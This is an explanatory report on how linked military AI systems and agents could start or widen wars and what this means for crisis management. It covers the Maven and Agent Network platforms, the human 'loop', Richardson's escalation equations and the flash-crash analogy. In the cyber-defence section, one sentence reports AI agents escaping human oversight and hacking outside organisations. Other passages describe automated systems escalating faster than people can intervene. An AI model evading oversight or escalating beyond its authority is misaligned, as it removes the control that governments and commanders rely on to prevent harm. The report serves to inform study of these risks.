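# How linked AI systems could start or widen wars, and what this means for crisis management

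## Escalation, crisis management and what it means for AI systems to be linked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, steer drones, shoot down missiles and defend computer networks. Many of these systems now pass information to one another. The systems of rival states also react to each other, even when they are not connected. Some researchers fear that a chain of such reactions could start or widen a war before any government understands what is happening. No known war has begun this way. The fear builds on older ideas about how conflicts grow and how governments contain them.

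### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict or its spread to new places, parties or kinds of warfare. Strategists call the first vertical escalation, for instance the first use of a heavier weapon, and the second horizontal escalation, for instance the spread of fighting into a neutral country. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, adds the condition that the act must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds exist only in people's minds, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

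A real event can fit more than one category of escalation. In 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. President Trump ordered an air strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, classes the cyber-attacks as horizontal escalation because they moved the fight into another domain. By RAND's reasoning, a network attack can also be vertical escalation.

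How escalation comes about matters for preventing it. The simplest case is deliberate escalation, in which a government knowingly raises the stakes. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British economy.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces drove into North Korea after expelling the North's army from the South. The United States did not realise how likely China was to intervene. China had tried to signal its intention, but too subtly, and did not realise that the message had not got through. Chinese troops entered the war, which continued for more than two years.

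Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities systematically.

Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A government can deter deliberate escalation by threatening to punish it or by making sure the other side would gain nothing from it. Threats do little against inadvertent escalation because the other side does not know it is about to cross a line, so someone has to tell it where the line is. Commanders need reliable equipment, clear rules of engagement and good training to prevent accidents. RAND notes that these remedies can conflict, since measures that deter an enemy may also make accidents more likely.

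Automated systems blur the distinction between inadvertent and accidental escalation. Suppose a commander approves a rule for returning fire, and months later the software applies it in a situation the commander never imagined. The commander approved the rule, but nobody chose to fire that particular shot, and the opponent sees only that it was fired.

Writers often picture escalation as a ladder. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in the 1960s. RAND objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder", because climbing takes effort, while escalation can happen unintentionally. RAND prefers the image of people crossing a steep mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. The slope also tends to get steeper once a crisis has begun. One reason, according to *Back to the Brink* from the Dutch strategic studies centre HCSS, is that not losing becomes a goal in itself, even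 where the original stakes were small.

### Managing a crisis and ending a conflict

Crisis management is what governments do to keep a confrontation from becoming a war, or a limited war from growing. Much of it is gaining time. American and Soviet warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks several times, once because someone had loaded a training tape by accident. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that people had time to check these alarms because the weapons were slow. Ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers took hours.

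Governments use that time to learn what the other side intends. This includes attribution, which means working out who carried out an act and whether anyone ordered it. The victim may not believe the answer. When the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, Washington insisted that it was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression.

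Governments also signal restraint, for example by announcing that a strike is over or by keeping forces back from a border. They look for a way out that the opponent can accept, and sometimes an outsider provides one. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base that had launched it. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli fighter during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences in return. According to The Forge, the exchange went on until Russia stepped in.

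None of this settled what Israel, Iran and Syria were fighting about. That would require conflict resolution, which means ending a conflict through negotiation, mediation and settlement. Crisis management can succeed while the dispute remains unresolved, and it may have to work within minutes. Conflict resolution usually takes months or years and needs parties who can make promises and keep them. A ceasefire lies between the two because it stops the fighting but may not lead to a settlement. The Korean armistice of 1953, for example, has held for decades without a peace treaty.

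### Military AI and the human "loop"

Three types of AI system matter here, and they enter a crisis by different routes.

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a person who makes the decision. It might rank possible targets or estimate how likely a neighbouring country is to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. An agent may have no weapon. It might search intelligence files, draft a plan or repair a network under attack, and it can be part of a decision-support system.

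*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways existing AI could influence a decision to go to war. Decision-support systems could shape what leaders believe about a threat while leaving the final choice to them. Automated self-defence could in effect make the choice, for instance when uncrewed submarines from two navies react to each other or when software responds to a cyber-attack. For decision support, Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces, and argue that fluent language models strengthen it because users credit them with judgement.

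Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Paul Scharre, who headed the group behind the Pentagon's first autonomous weapons policy, sets out the usual scheme in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

- With a human *in* the loop, the machine does its task, then stops and waits for approval before it goes on.
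- With a human *on* the loop, the machine keeps going unless its supervisor intervenes.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can watch the machine and stop it in time. Scharre's everyday example is a thermostat in an empty house: the owner finds out how it behaved on coming home.

These arrangements differ in how much harm a faulty system can do before someone corrects it. Scharre calls this the system's damage potential, and it depends on the task, the surroundings and the delay before a person can act. A fast system with a slow supervisor can do great damage even if the supervisor can switch it off. For that reason, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counts some weapons with a human on the loop as out-of-the-loop weapons in practice. The 2012 US definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted in Robillard's *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us*, also covers weapons that a human supervises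 and can override.

Requiring human approval does not guarantee that mistakes will be caught either. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. The operator approved the shot, and the jet's crew died. Scharre still sees value in requiring approval because it separates each engagement from the next and gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong.

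### Three kinds of link

AI systems are linked when the outputs of one become the inputs of another, or when they share a model or supplier.

The most familiar link is a data connection within one side's forces. A radar passes a track to software that classifies it, the software passes a label to a program that proposes a response, and a weapon or a commander receives the proposal. Engineers call parts of a system tightly coupled when there is little time or slack between an event in one and its effect in another. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have accidents, however careful their operators are. Adding systems makes the problem worse, because testing each one alone does not test how pairs of them interact. Among *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so ten systems form 45 pairs and twenty form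 190.

Rival systems can also be linked without any shared connection, because each observes and reacts to the other. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close together during a political crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, since waiting could mean losing the whole swarm. A sudden movement, a malfunction or sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could then set off an exchange of fire. Neither side can test this interaction beforehand, because no military gives its software to an enemy. The digital-rights group EFF considers such interactions between opposing nations' systems even more important than those inside a single military. Altmann and Sauer note that this mechanism does not operate where only one side has such weapons.

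A third kind of link exists where systems depend on the same models, data or suppliers. These systems can fail together without exchanging any signal, because they share the same flaw. Scharre raises the possibility of one fault recurring in every weapon of the same type, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of AI networks. Recent supply agreements make this a practical concern. Erskine and Miller record that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply AI for American defence and security work through defence-industry partners. If two agencies, or two allies, ask the same underlying model about the same ambiguous radar track, they may get the same wrong answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

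One incident could involve all three. A shared flaw might produce a false warning, data connections might carry it to a ship's defences, and the ship's sudden manoeuvre might trigger the other side's systems.

### Where the idea of a "flash war" came from

A flash war is a conflict in which interacting automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015) contains an early use of the term. Alexander Velez-Green, who wrote it, was a research intern at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in a programme that Scharre was directing by 2016.

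The essay's main example is a cyber conflict. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's infrastructure, A's defences respond in the same way, and the exchange spreads to new networks. Velez-Green adds that even if people noticed the escalation early, neither country could safely stop alone, because the first to stop would leave itself exposed.

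Scharre's 2016 report developed the comparison with financial markets but noted that, while regulators can halt trading when prices fall too fast, nobody has the authority to order a pause in war. Scharre used the term "flash war" in Foreign Policy in 2018, by which time it was spreading among serving officers. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018), which won a prize at a US military college, opens with an imagined nuclear exchange between the United States and China that kills millions in under two hours. Neither side in the story had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and leaders on both sides authorised the strikes, so on this view a flash war does not require machines that fire on their own.

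The idea contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that links between AI systems can start or widen a war, and the second is that they can do so faster than governments can respond.

There is good reason to doubt that links between AI systems could start a war by themselves. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an October 2024 essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. It is easier to argue that links could widen a war, since that requires only a war or crisis that people have already begun. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from the book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes people choosing to start a war, then losing the ability to control its escalation or to end it when they want. Scharre thought this unlikely in the near or medium term, and in an interview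 with Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 still expected the shift to whole battlefields running at machine speed to take decades. However, two automatic defences could set each other off well before then.

Ships, aircraft and ammunition take time to travel, which slows even a fully automated battle, but software can act across a network almost instantly. Scharre therefore expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI in cyberwarfare. Linked systems could also widen a war over several days, with officials approving every step based on the same bad information. Such a case would be evidence that linked systems can widen a war, but not that they do so quickly.

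## Which military and cyber systems are being connected

The best-documented network of linked military AI systems is the Maven Smart System, an American software platform for finding and striking targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir has been the main contractor since. Other armed forces and cyber defenders are also building networks, but most publish much less about them.

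### From a drone's video to a strike

Suppose an American drone films a lorry carrying a missile launcher. The table traces that video through Maven. It is based on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Takes in the video alongside satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents | Choose where to send the drone |
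| Detection | Picks out the launcher and draws a yellow box around it | Check that the label is right |
| Fusion | Puts the launcher on a live map with other intelligence, friendly forces and civilians | Compare the sources |
| Recommendation | Ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, by time, distance and fuel | Select the target and compare the options |
| Approval | Passes on the order | Order the strike |
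| Assessment | Brings in new pictures of the target | Judge whether the strike worked |

Software handles most of the tasks between one human action and the next. It also feeds pictures of the damage back into the choice of the next target.

A former chief technology officer for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. In March 2026 Palantir described a setup in which Maven took in detections from an outside AI system and an AI agent answered questions about them. If the outside system mistook a lorry for a launcher, the analyst might see the error only in the agent's well-written answer.

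A person orders the strike in Maven, but some older weapons can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a separate order for each shot. ARI, an American AI policy group, gives the examples of the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Aegis naval combat system and the Patriot air-defence system. These weapons follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out afterwards why they fired. ARI argues that modern machine-learning systems are less predictable, especially in conditions unlike those in their training data.

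### How large and fast Maven has become

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to figures the Pentagon's James Mazol gave at a conference covered in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Every American regional command uses the platform, as do NATO allies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In 2024 the Middle East command's version drew on 179 data sources. Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe a feature that automatically sends approved intelligence to partners' networks, so some of these connections cross national borders.

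The Pentagon wants to go further and connect the sensors and weapons of all its services, along with the command systems of key allies. It calls this plan Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It requested $2.3 billion for 2027 to advance the plan through Maven and a companion system. However, the US Government Accountability Office reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals for tracking its progress.

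In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping, said at a Palantir conference that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. That figure is a claimed capacity, and commanders may act on fewer recommendations.

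### AI in the war with Iran

The United States used Maven on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. CSIS writes that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. These figures count the targets struck but do not include how many of them Maven found first, how many recommendations people rejected or how many strikes were mistakes.

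Most of what is known about language models in the war comes from journalists, who reported that American forces used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, through Maven. AI also spread beyond targeting. At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, technology specialists worked beside the operators and built dozens of trial applications during the war, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*.

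A deadly strike on a school in Minab during the war also raised questions about the Pentagon's push for AI targeting, which Livingstone (2026) describes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. ARI refers to documented targeting errors in the campaign and says it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the AI's recommendations properly. Old intelligence or a human mistake could also cause a wrong strike, so an error alone does not prove that AI chose the target. To identify the cause, investigators would need a record of what the software recommended and what each person checked.

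### The Pentagon's plans for AI agents

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, lists seven priority projects in an AI strategy that its head, Pete Hegseth, signed in January. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

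Several of Hegseth's orders make it easier to connect systems. Programme managers must open their software's interfaces so that other companies can connect to it. Any office that refuses the AI chief's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. New AI models should reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend.

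Frequent updates make a connected network harder to test, because replacing one of 20 systems means testing the new one with each of the other 19. If suppliers release new models every few months, some part of the network will nearly always be new.

The department launched Agent Network in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". It adds that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites a defence intelligence official outside the project, who said that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that tracking how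 each one performs was a major challenge. The official expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

In a separate reorganisation, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command was still being set up in early December, when an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for the next steps (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo*).

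The main published American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. According to the Department of War's summary, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring someone to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive defines its categories mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. A network like Maven, in which a person orders each strike, is therefore not an autonomous weapon under the directive, however much of the earlier work is automatic.

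The rule may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect American and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. A Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

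### Russia, Ukraine and China

Russia spent two decades trying to build a single command system that would link every sensor, headquarters and weapon. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* shows that the war in Ukraine pushed Russia towards smaller tools for particular jobs. One of these, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. A Russian colonel has made the official wartime claim that drones carry out up to 80 percent of fire missions and that Russian forces strike about 300 targets a day.

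Svod is a more ambitious attempt to give Russian commanders and front-line units a shared picture of the fighting, using data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced it in August 2025. According to *Russia to Deploy 'Svod' AI System on Battlefield*, on the Ukrainian news site 112.ua, testing ended that December and deployment was to follow. Svod may not work well, since an earlier Russian system with similar aims had unreliable data links and was vulnerable to jamming, and CSIS is unsure whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of older projects.

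Russian doctrine leaves formal authority with human commanders and gives AI a supporting role, but practice may be moving beyond this. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is gradually moving towards autonomous decisions, particularly close to the front line.

Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, puts reports from drones, satellites and observers on a shared digital map. Maven, part of the American network, also supplied target coordinates to Ukrainian forces in 2022. Some Ukrainian weapons may use software to complete the final stage of an attack without human approval, after a person has launched them. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites several reports of this in loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area before diving onto a target.

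Less is public about China. The US Defense Department's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI would help find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes against them. This is a rival's account of what China hopes to do, with little information on how well any working system performs or who must approve its recommendations. The evidence about which models Chinese researchers use is firmer. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Llama, a model the American company Meta lets anyone download.

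### AI agents in cyber defence

Networks are easier to automate than battlefields because everything in them is already digital. In April 2026 US Army Cyber Command set up a small team, Task Force Lexington, to build AI agents. By October it had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents, including some that act as network analysts, as *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports. The task force trains the agents in an isolated test environment, then gradually lets them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. People check an agent's work and retrain it before moving to the next task.

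Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none of its agents had yet strayed and credited tight limits on what they may do. But Eubank also said the command intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". That record therefore comes from agents under tighter control than the command plans for later ones. Agents made by leading AI companies have already escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations.

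The Army is also preparing Project Griffin, a larger set of agents to defend its networks. More than 100 companies applied to build it, and the Army narrowed the field to two. The Army wants these agents because attackers also use AI, which leaves defenders less time to respond. That time pressure will also make it harder to have a person check every step.

### Why fewer people may be able to stop a strike

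A rule that someone must approve each strike covers only the last decision. Bode argues that human agency, the ability to make choices and act, is now spread among people and machines at many points in a network. Programmers choose how an algorithm ranks targets, other people prepare its training data, and analysts work with its results. By the time a commander sees a recommendation, these choices have determined which targets appear. Bode warns that the human in the loop may then be "ornamental", appearing to have control but having little effect on the outcome.

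Connecting systems also means that people no longer move data between them by hand. Stanley has said that targeting used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. Manual transfers were slow and tedious, but at each one someone could notice that a location looked wrong. A single platform can remove those chances to catch errors even if the approval rule stays the same.

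The people who remain may also be less independent of one another. Suppose three people check a target and each would catch half of all errors. If their checks are independent, one error in eight gets past all three. If they rely on the same display and miss the same errors, one in two gets through.

A heavy workload also leaves little time to check each recommendation. If a 20-person cell received 1,000 recommendations an hour and did nothing but review them, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Some approvals in Gaza reportedly took only 20 seconds and amounted to confirming that the target was male, according to *The Autonomous Conductor*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares.

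There is a serious case that a smaller team could examine each target more carefully than a large one did if software gathered the data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, has said that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and only 3 percent analysing it. Many of the 2,000 people in the older cell probably had no power to stop a strike anyway. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. But the exercise it cites compared performance and staff numbers, which doesn't show whether the smaller team catches as many mistakes. A better test would be to plant false targets in an exercise and count how many each team rejects.

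### Which links already exist

Data connections within one side's forces are already common, and some reach allies. Shared models and suppliers are also common. Claude powered Maven's language functions, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". This dependence became a problem in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. The Pentagon also reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to use their technology on classified networks. With several suppliers, one flaw is less likely to affect every user, unless all users choose the same model.

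Rivals can also use the same models. Russian developers adapt Meta's Llama, France's Mistral and China's Qwen for military use, while Meta supplies AI for American defence work. A weakness in Llama could therefore appear in both sides' systems during a crisis, although each side's changes to the model might remove it or reduce its effect.

Rivals' systems are also linked through their actions, but usually with people in between. When a Russian drone hits a Ukrainian position, the loss appears on Ukrainian screens and an officer decides how to respond. Fully automated exchanges are still mostly a future possibility. The Army's cyber agents work inside its own network, and Eubank did not describe any that automatically strike back at an intruder. A Phalanx gun can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person, but the exchange ends there because the missile cannot fire back.

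## How opposing systems can drive each other upward

Two automated systems can push a crisis upward when each one's response triggers a further response from the other. Suppose rival states A and B both use software to estimate how likely the other is to attack. A's software puts the chance at 70 percent, so A moves its missile launchers out of their garages as a sensible precaution. An attacker would also do this first, so B's software raises its own estimate, and B moves its launchers too. A's software detects the movement, which appears to confirm its original forecast. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed* (2026) describes a loop of this kind and calls it "algorithmic anticipation", because each side responds to what it predicts the other will do. Nobody has documented such a loop between two military AI systems.

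Software can overestimate the risk of attack if it ignores how its own side's moves affect the opponent. Suppose A's software starts with a 20 percent chance that B will attack, and launchers are three times as likely to leave their garages before an attack as at other times. One sighting raises the estimate to 43 percent. A second, which the software treats as independent, raises it to 69 percent. But if B moved its launchers only because A had moved its own, B would have done so whether or not it planned to attack. The sightings carry no information about B's plans, and the estimate should have stayed at 20 percent. To avoid this error, the software needs a record of its own side's moves and a good estimate of how a frightened but peaceful opponent would react to them.

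Governments got into such loops long before they had computers. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so it had to build more ships when those navies grew. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives this as a historical example of a fixed reaction rule. Lord Grey, foreign secretary when Britain entered the war, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war".

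### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began turning this idea into equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the war. In his model, a country's arms grow in response to its rival's. The burden of its own arms slows that growth, and a constant term represents its grievances. The economist Kenneth Boulding later used the same equations to model how aggressive each side is (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017, *A critique of the Richardson equations*). That version is closer to what happens in a crisis, when the two sides may raise their readiness many times before either can build a new weapon.

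The model is easiest to follow in rounds:

x(next) = g + k₁·y

y(next) = h + k₂·x

Here x and y are the two sides' levels of military activity, for example the number of units on alert. The constants g and h are what each side would do if the other did nothing. The response factors, k₁ and k₂, measure how strongly each side reacts to the other. Putting the second equation into the first shows what happens to x after two rounds:

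x(two rounds later) = g + k₁·h + k₁·k₂·x

Every two rounds, the old level is multiplied by k₁·k₂ and a constant is added. If the product is below 1, the effect of past levels fades and x settles at (g + k₁·h) / (1 − k₁·k₂). If the product is 1 or more, x never settles.

The table shows each side's level when both start at zero, g and h are 1, and both sides have the same response factor. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these factors for military AI.

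| Round | Response factor 0.8 | Response factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 164.5 |

At a factor of 0.8, each side settles at 5, five times what either would have done alone. That level rises steeply as the factor approaches 1, reaching 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. Beckmann and colleagues suggest treating some level as the threshold at which a dispute turns into open fighting. If that threshold were 8, two sides with factors of 0.9 would cross it even though their levels eventually settle.

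One restrained side can sometimes make up for an aggressive one, because the outcome depends on the product of the two sides' response multipliers. If A answers with 1.5 times what it receives and B with half, the product is 0.75 and both levels settle. If B instead answers with 0.8 times, the product is 1.2 and both levels keep rising, even though B always does less than A just did.

A policy of replying with less force than one received may also fail if the software overestimates the attack. If a government sets its replies at 90 percent of the attack but its software overestimates attacks by 30 percent, the real response factor is 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. A factor above 1 can also come from the system's goal. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* argues that escalation may be the best immediate move for a system built to win the battle, even if both sides end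 up worse off.

Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each country responds to each rival at 0.6 times that rival's level. Any two alone would settle, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, which is less than 1. With all three involved, each reacts to two rivals at once, and their levels grow by about 20 percent a round. But an outsider can also calm two rivals. Beckmann and colleagues model a peacekeeper that gets more involved as the fighting worsens and pushes both sides' levels down. In one of their examples, the rivals' levels rise and fall in cycles, whereas without the peacekeeper they would have grown without limit.

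The outcome also depends on whether a system reacts to the other side's level or to changes in it. In a version of the model where each side reacts only to changes, Beckmann and colleagues find that both return to their normal levels if each answers an increase with a smaller one. A warning system designed this way would stop adding to the crisis once the other side stopped moving, but it might also fail to react to a large force that had built up slowly.

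### What speed changes

With both factors at 1.1, a disturbance such as a false alarm grows by 10 percent each round and doubles in about seven rounds. Doubling takes about a week if each round lasts a day, and about 73 seconds if each round lasts ten seconds. If officials needed five minutes to step in, the faster disturbance would have grown to 17 times its original size by then.

At 0.8, a disturbance halves in about three rounds, so faster systems also calm down sooner. In this model, speed affects how long a spiral takes but not whether one starts, which depends on the response factors. In practice, speed may raise the response factors, because an operator with less time to check a warning is more likely to overreact to it.

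Slow reactions can also destabilize a confrontation. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study a version of Richardson's original equations in which countries act on old information. They find that stability requires the product of the two sides' self-restraint to exceed the product of their mutual fear, which is the same test as k₁·k₂ < 1. The delay must also stay below a limit, beyond which each side keeps overshooting and the balance breaks down. If self-restraint is 1 and fear is 0.8 on both sides, measured per year, the limit is about ten and a half months.

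This result is about gathering intelligence, debating budgets and building factories, so it does not support letting machines return fire in seconds. It also depends on each country responding slowly to its own level of arms. If the only delay is in news of the rival, that delay cannot by itself make these equations unstable.

### How well the model fits real rivals

Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances before 1914 and found the rapid growth it predicted. Smith points out that other causes could produce the same curve, such as a powerful arms industry in each country or a response to some third country. *Forecasting Defense Spending of Conflicting Parties under Uncertainty* (Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko, 2026) applies a round-by-round version of the model to a more recent case, Ukraine and Russia. Ukraine's defence budget rose from $41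 billion in 2022 to $84 billion in 2025, and Russia's from $88 billion to $175 billion. Both budgets roughly doubled, as they might if each side were reacting to the other, but the countries were at war throughout, and each would have needed to replace its losses whatever the other spent.

The wider evidence for the model is weak. According to Smith, most surveys find little evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers. Beckmann and colleagues tested the model on news data from the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and one of its important predictions failed. They conclude that the model is of limited use for describing how real conflicts escalate.

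Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, but a program with a fixed rule does not, so the model may suit automated systems better than the countries it was made for. A single response factor may be too simple for newer AI systems, whose responses depend on context. Researchers have begun to study how these systems behave in simulated crises.

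### The $23.7 million book

Two pricing programs on Amazon provided an unusually clear example in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, while used copies started at $35.54. He worked out the sellers' rules by watching the prices change, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

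Each rule made sense alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. But the two factors multiply to about 1.268, so prices rose by 27 percent a day and doubled in just under three days. Eisen recorded one price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same rate bring that figure to within $100 of the $23,698,655.93 at which the price peaked on 18 April.

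Profnath always charged less than bordeebook, but only by a fraction of a percent. To stop the spiral, it would have had to charge less than 79 percent of bordeebook's price.

The spiral was also slow. At 27 percent a day, a price of $135 takes about seven weeks to reach the peak, and either seller could have stepped in at any point. Both had left their programs running without a price limit. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 four days later. The price was rising more slowly than before, but the reset had evidently not removed the cause.

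### The flash crash of May 2010

The flash war takes its name from the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which involved many more programs and a great deal of human fear. The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings in September 2010. Their report is one of three documents collected in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its account at length.

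Much of the trading took place in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the share prices of 500 large American companies. Traders were already nervous that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It set its selling program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

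High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. But they and the other middlemen in the E-mini were never willing to hold more than about 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb an order of that size. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a post by the economist Donald Marron, describes the resulting loop, in which the program's sales increased trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

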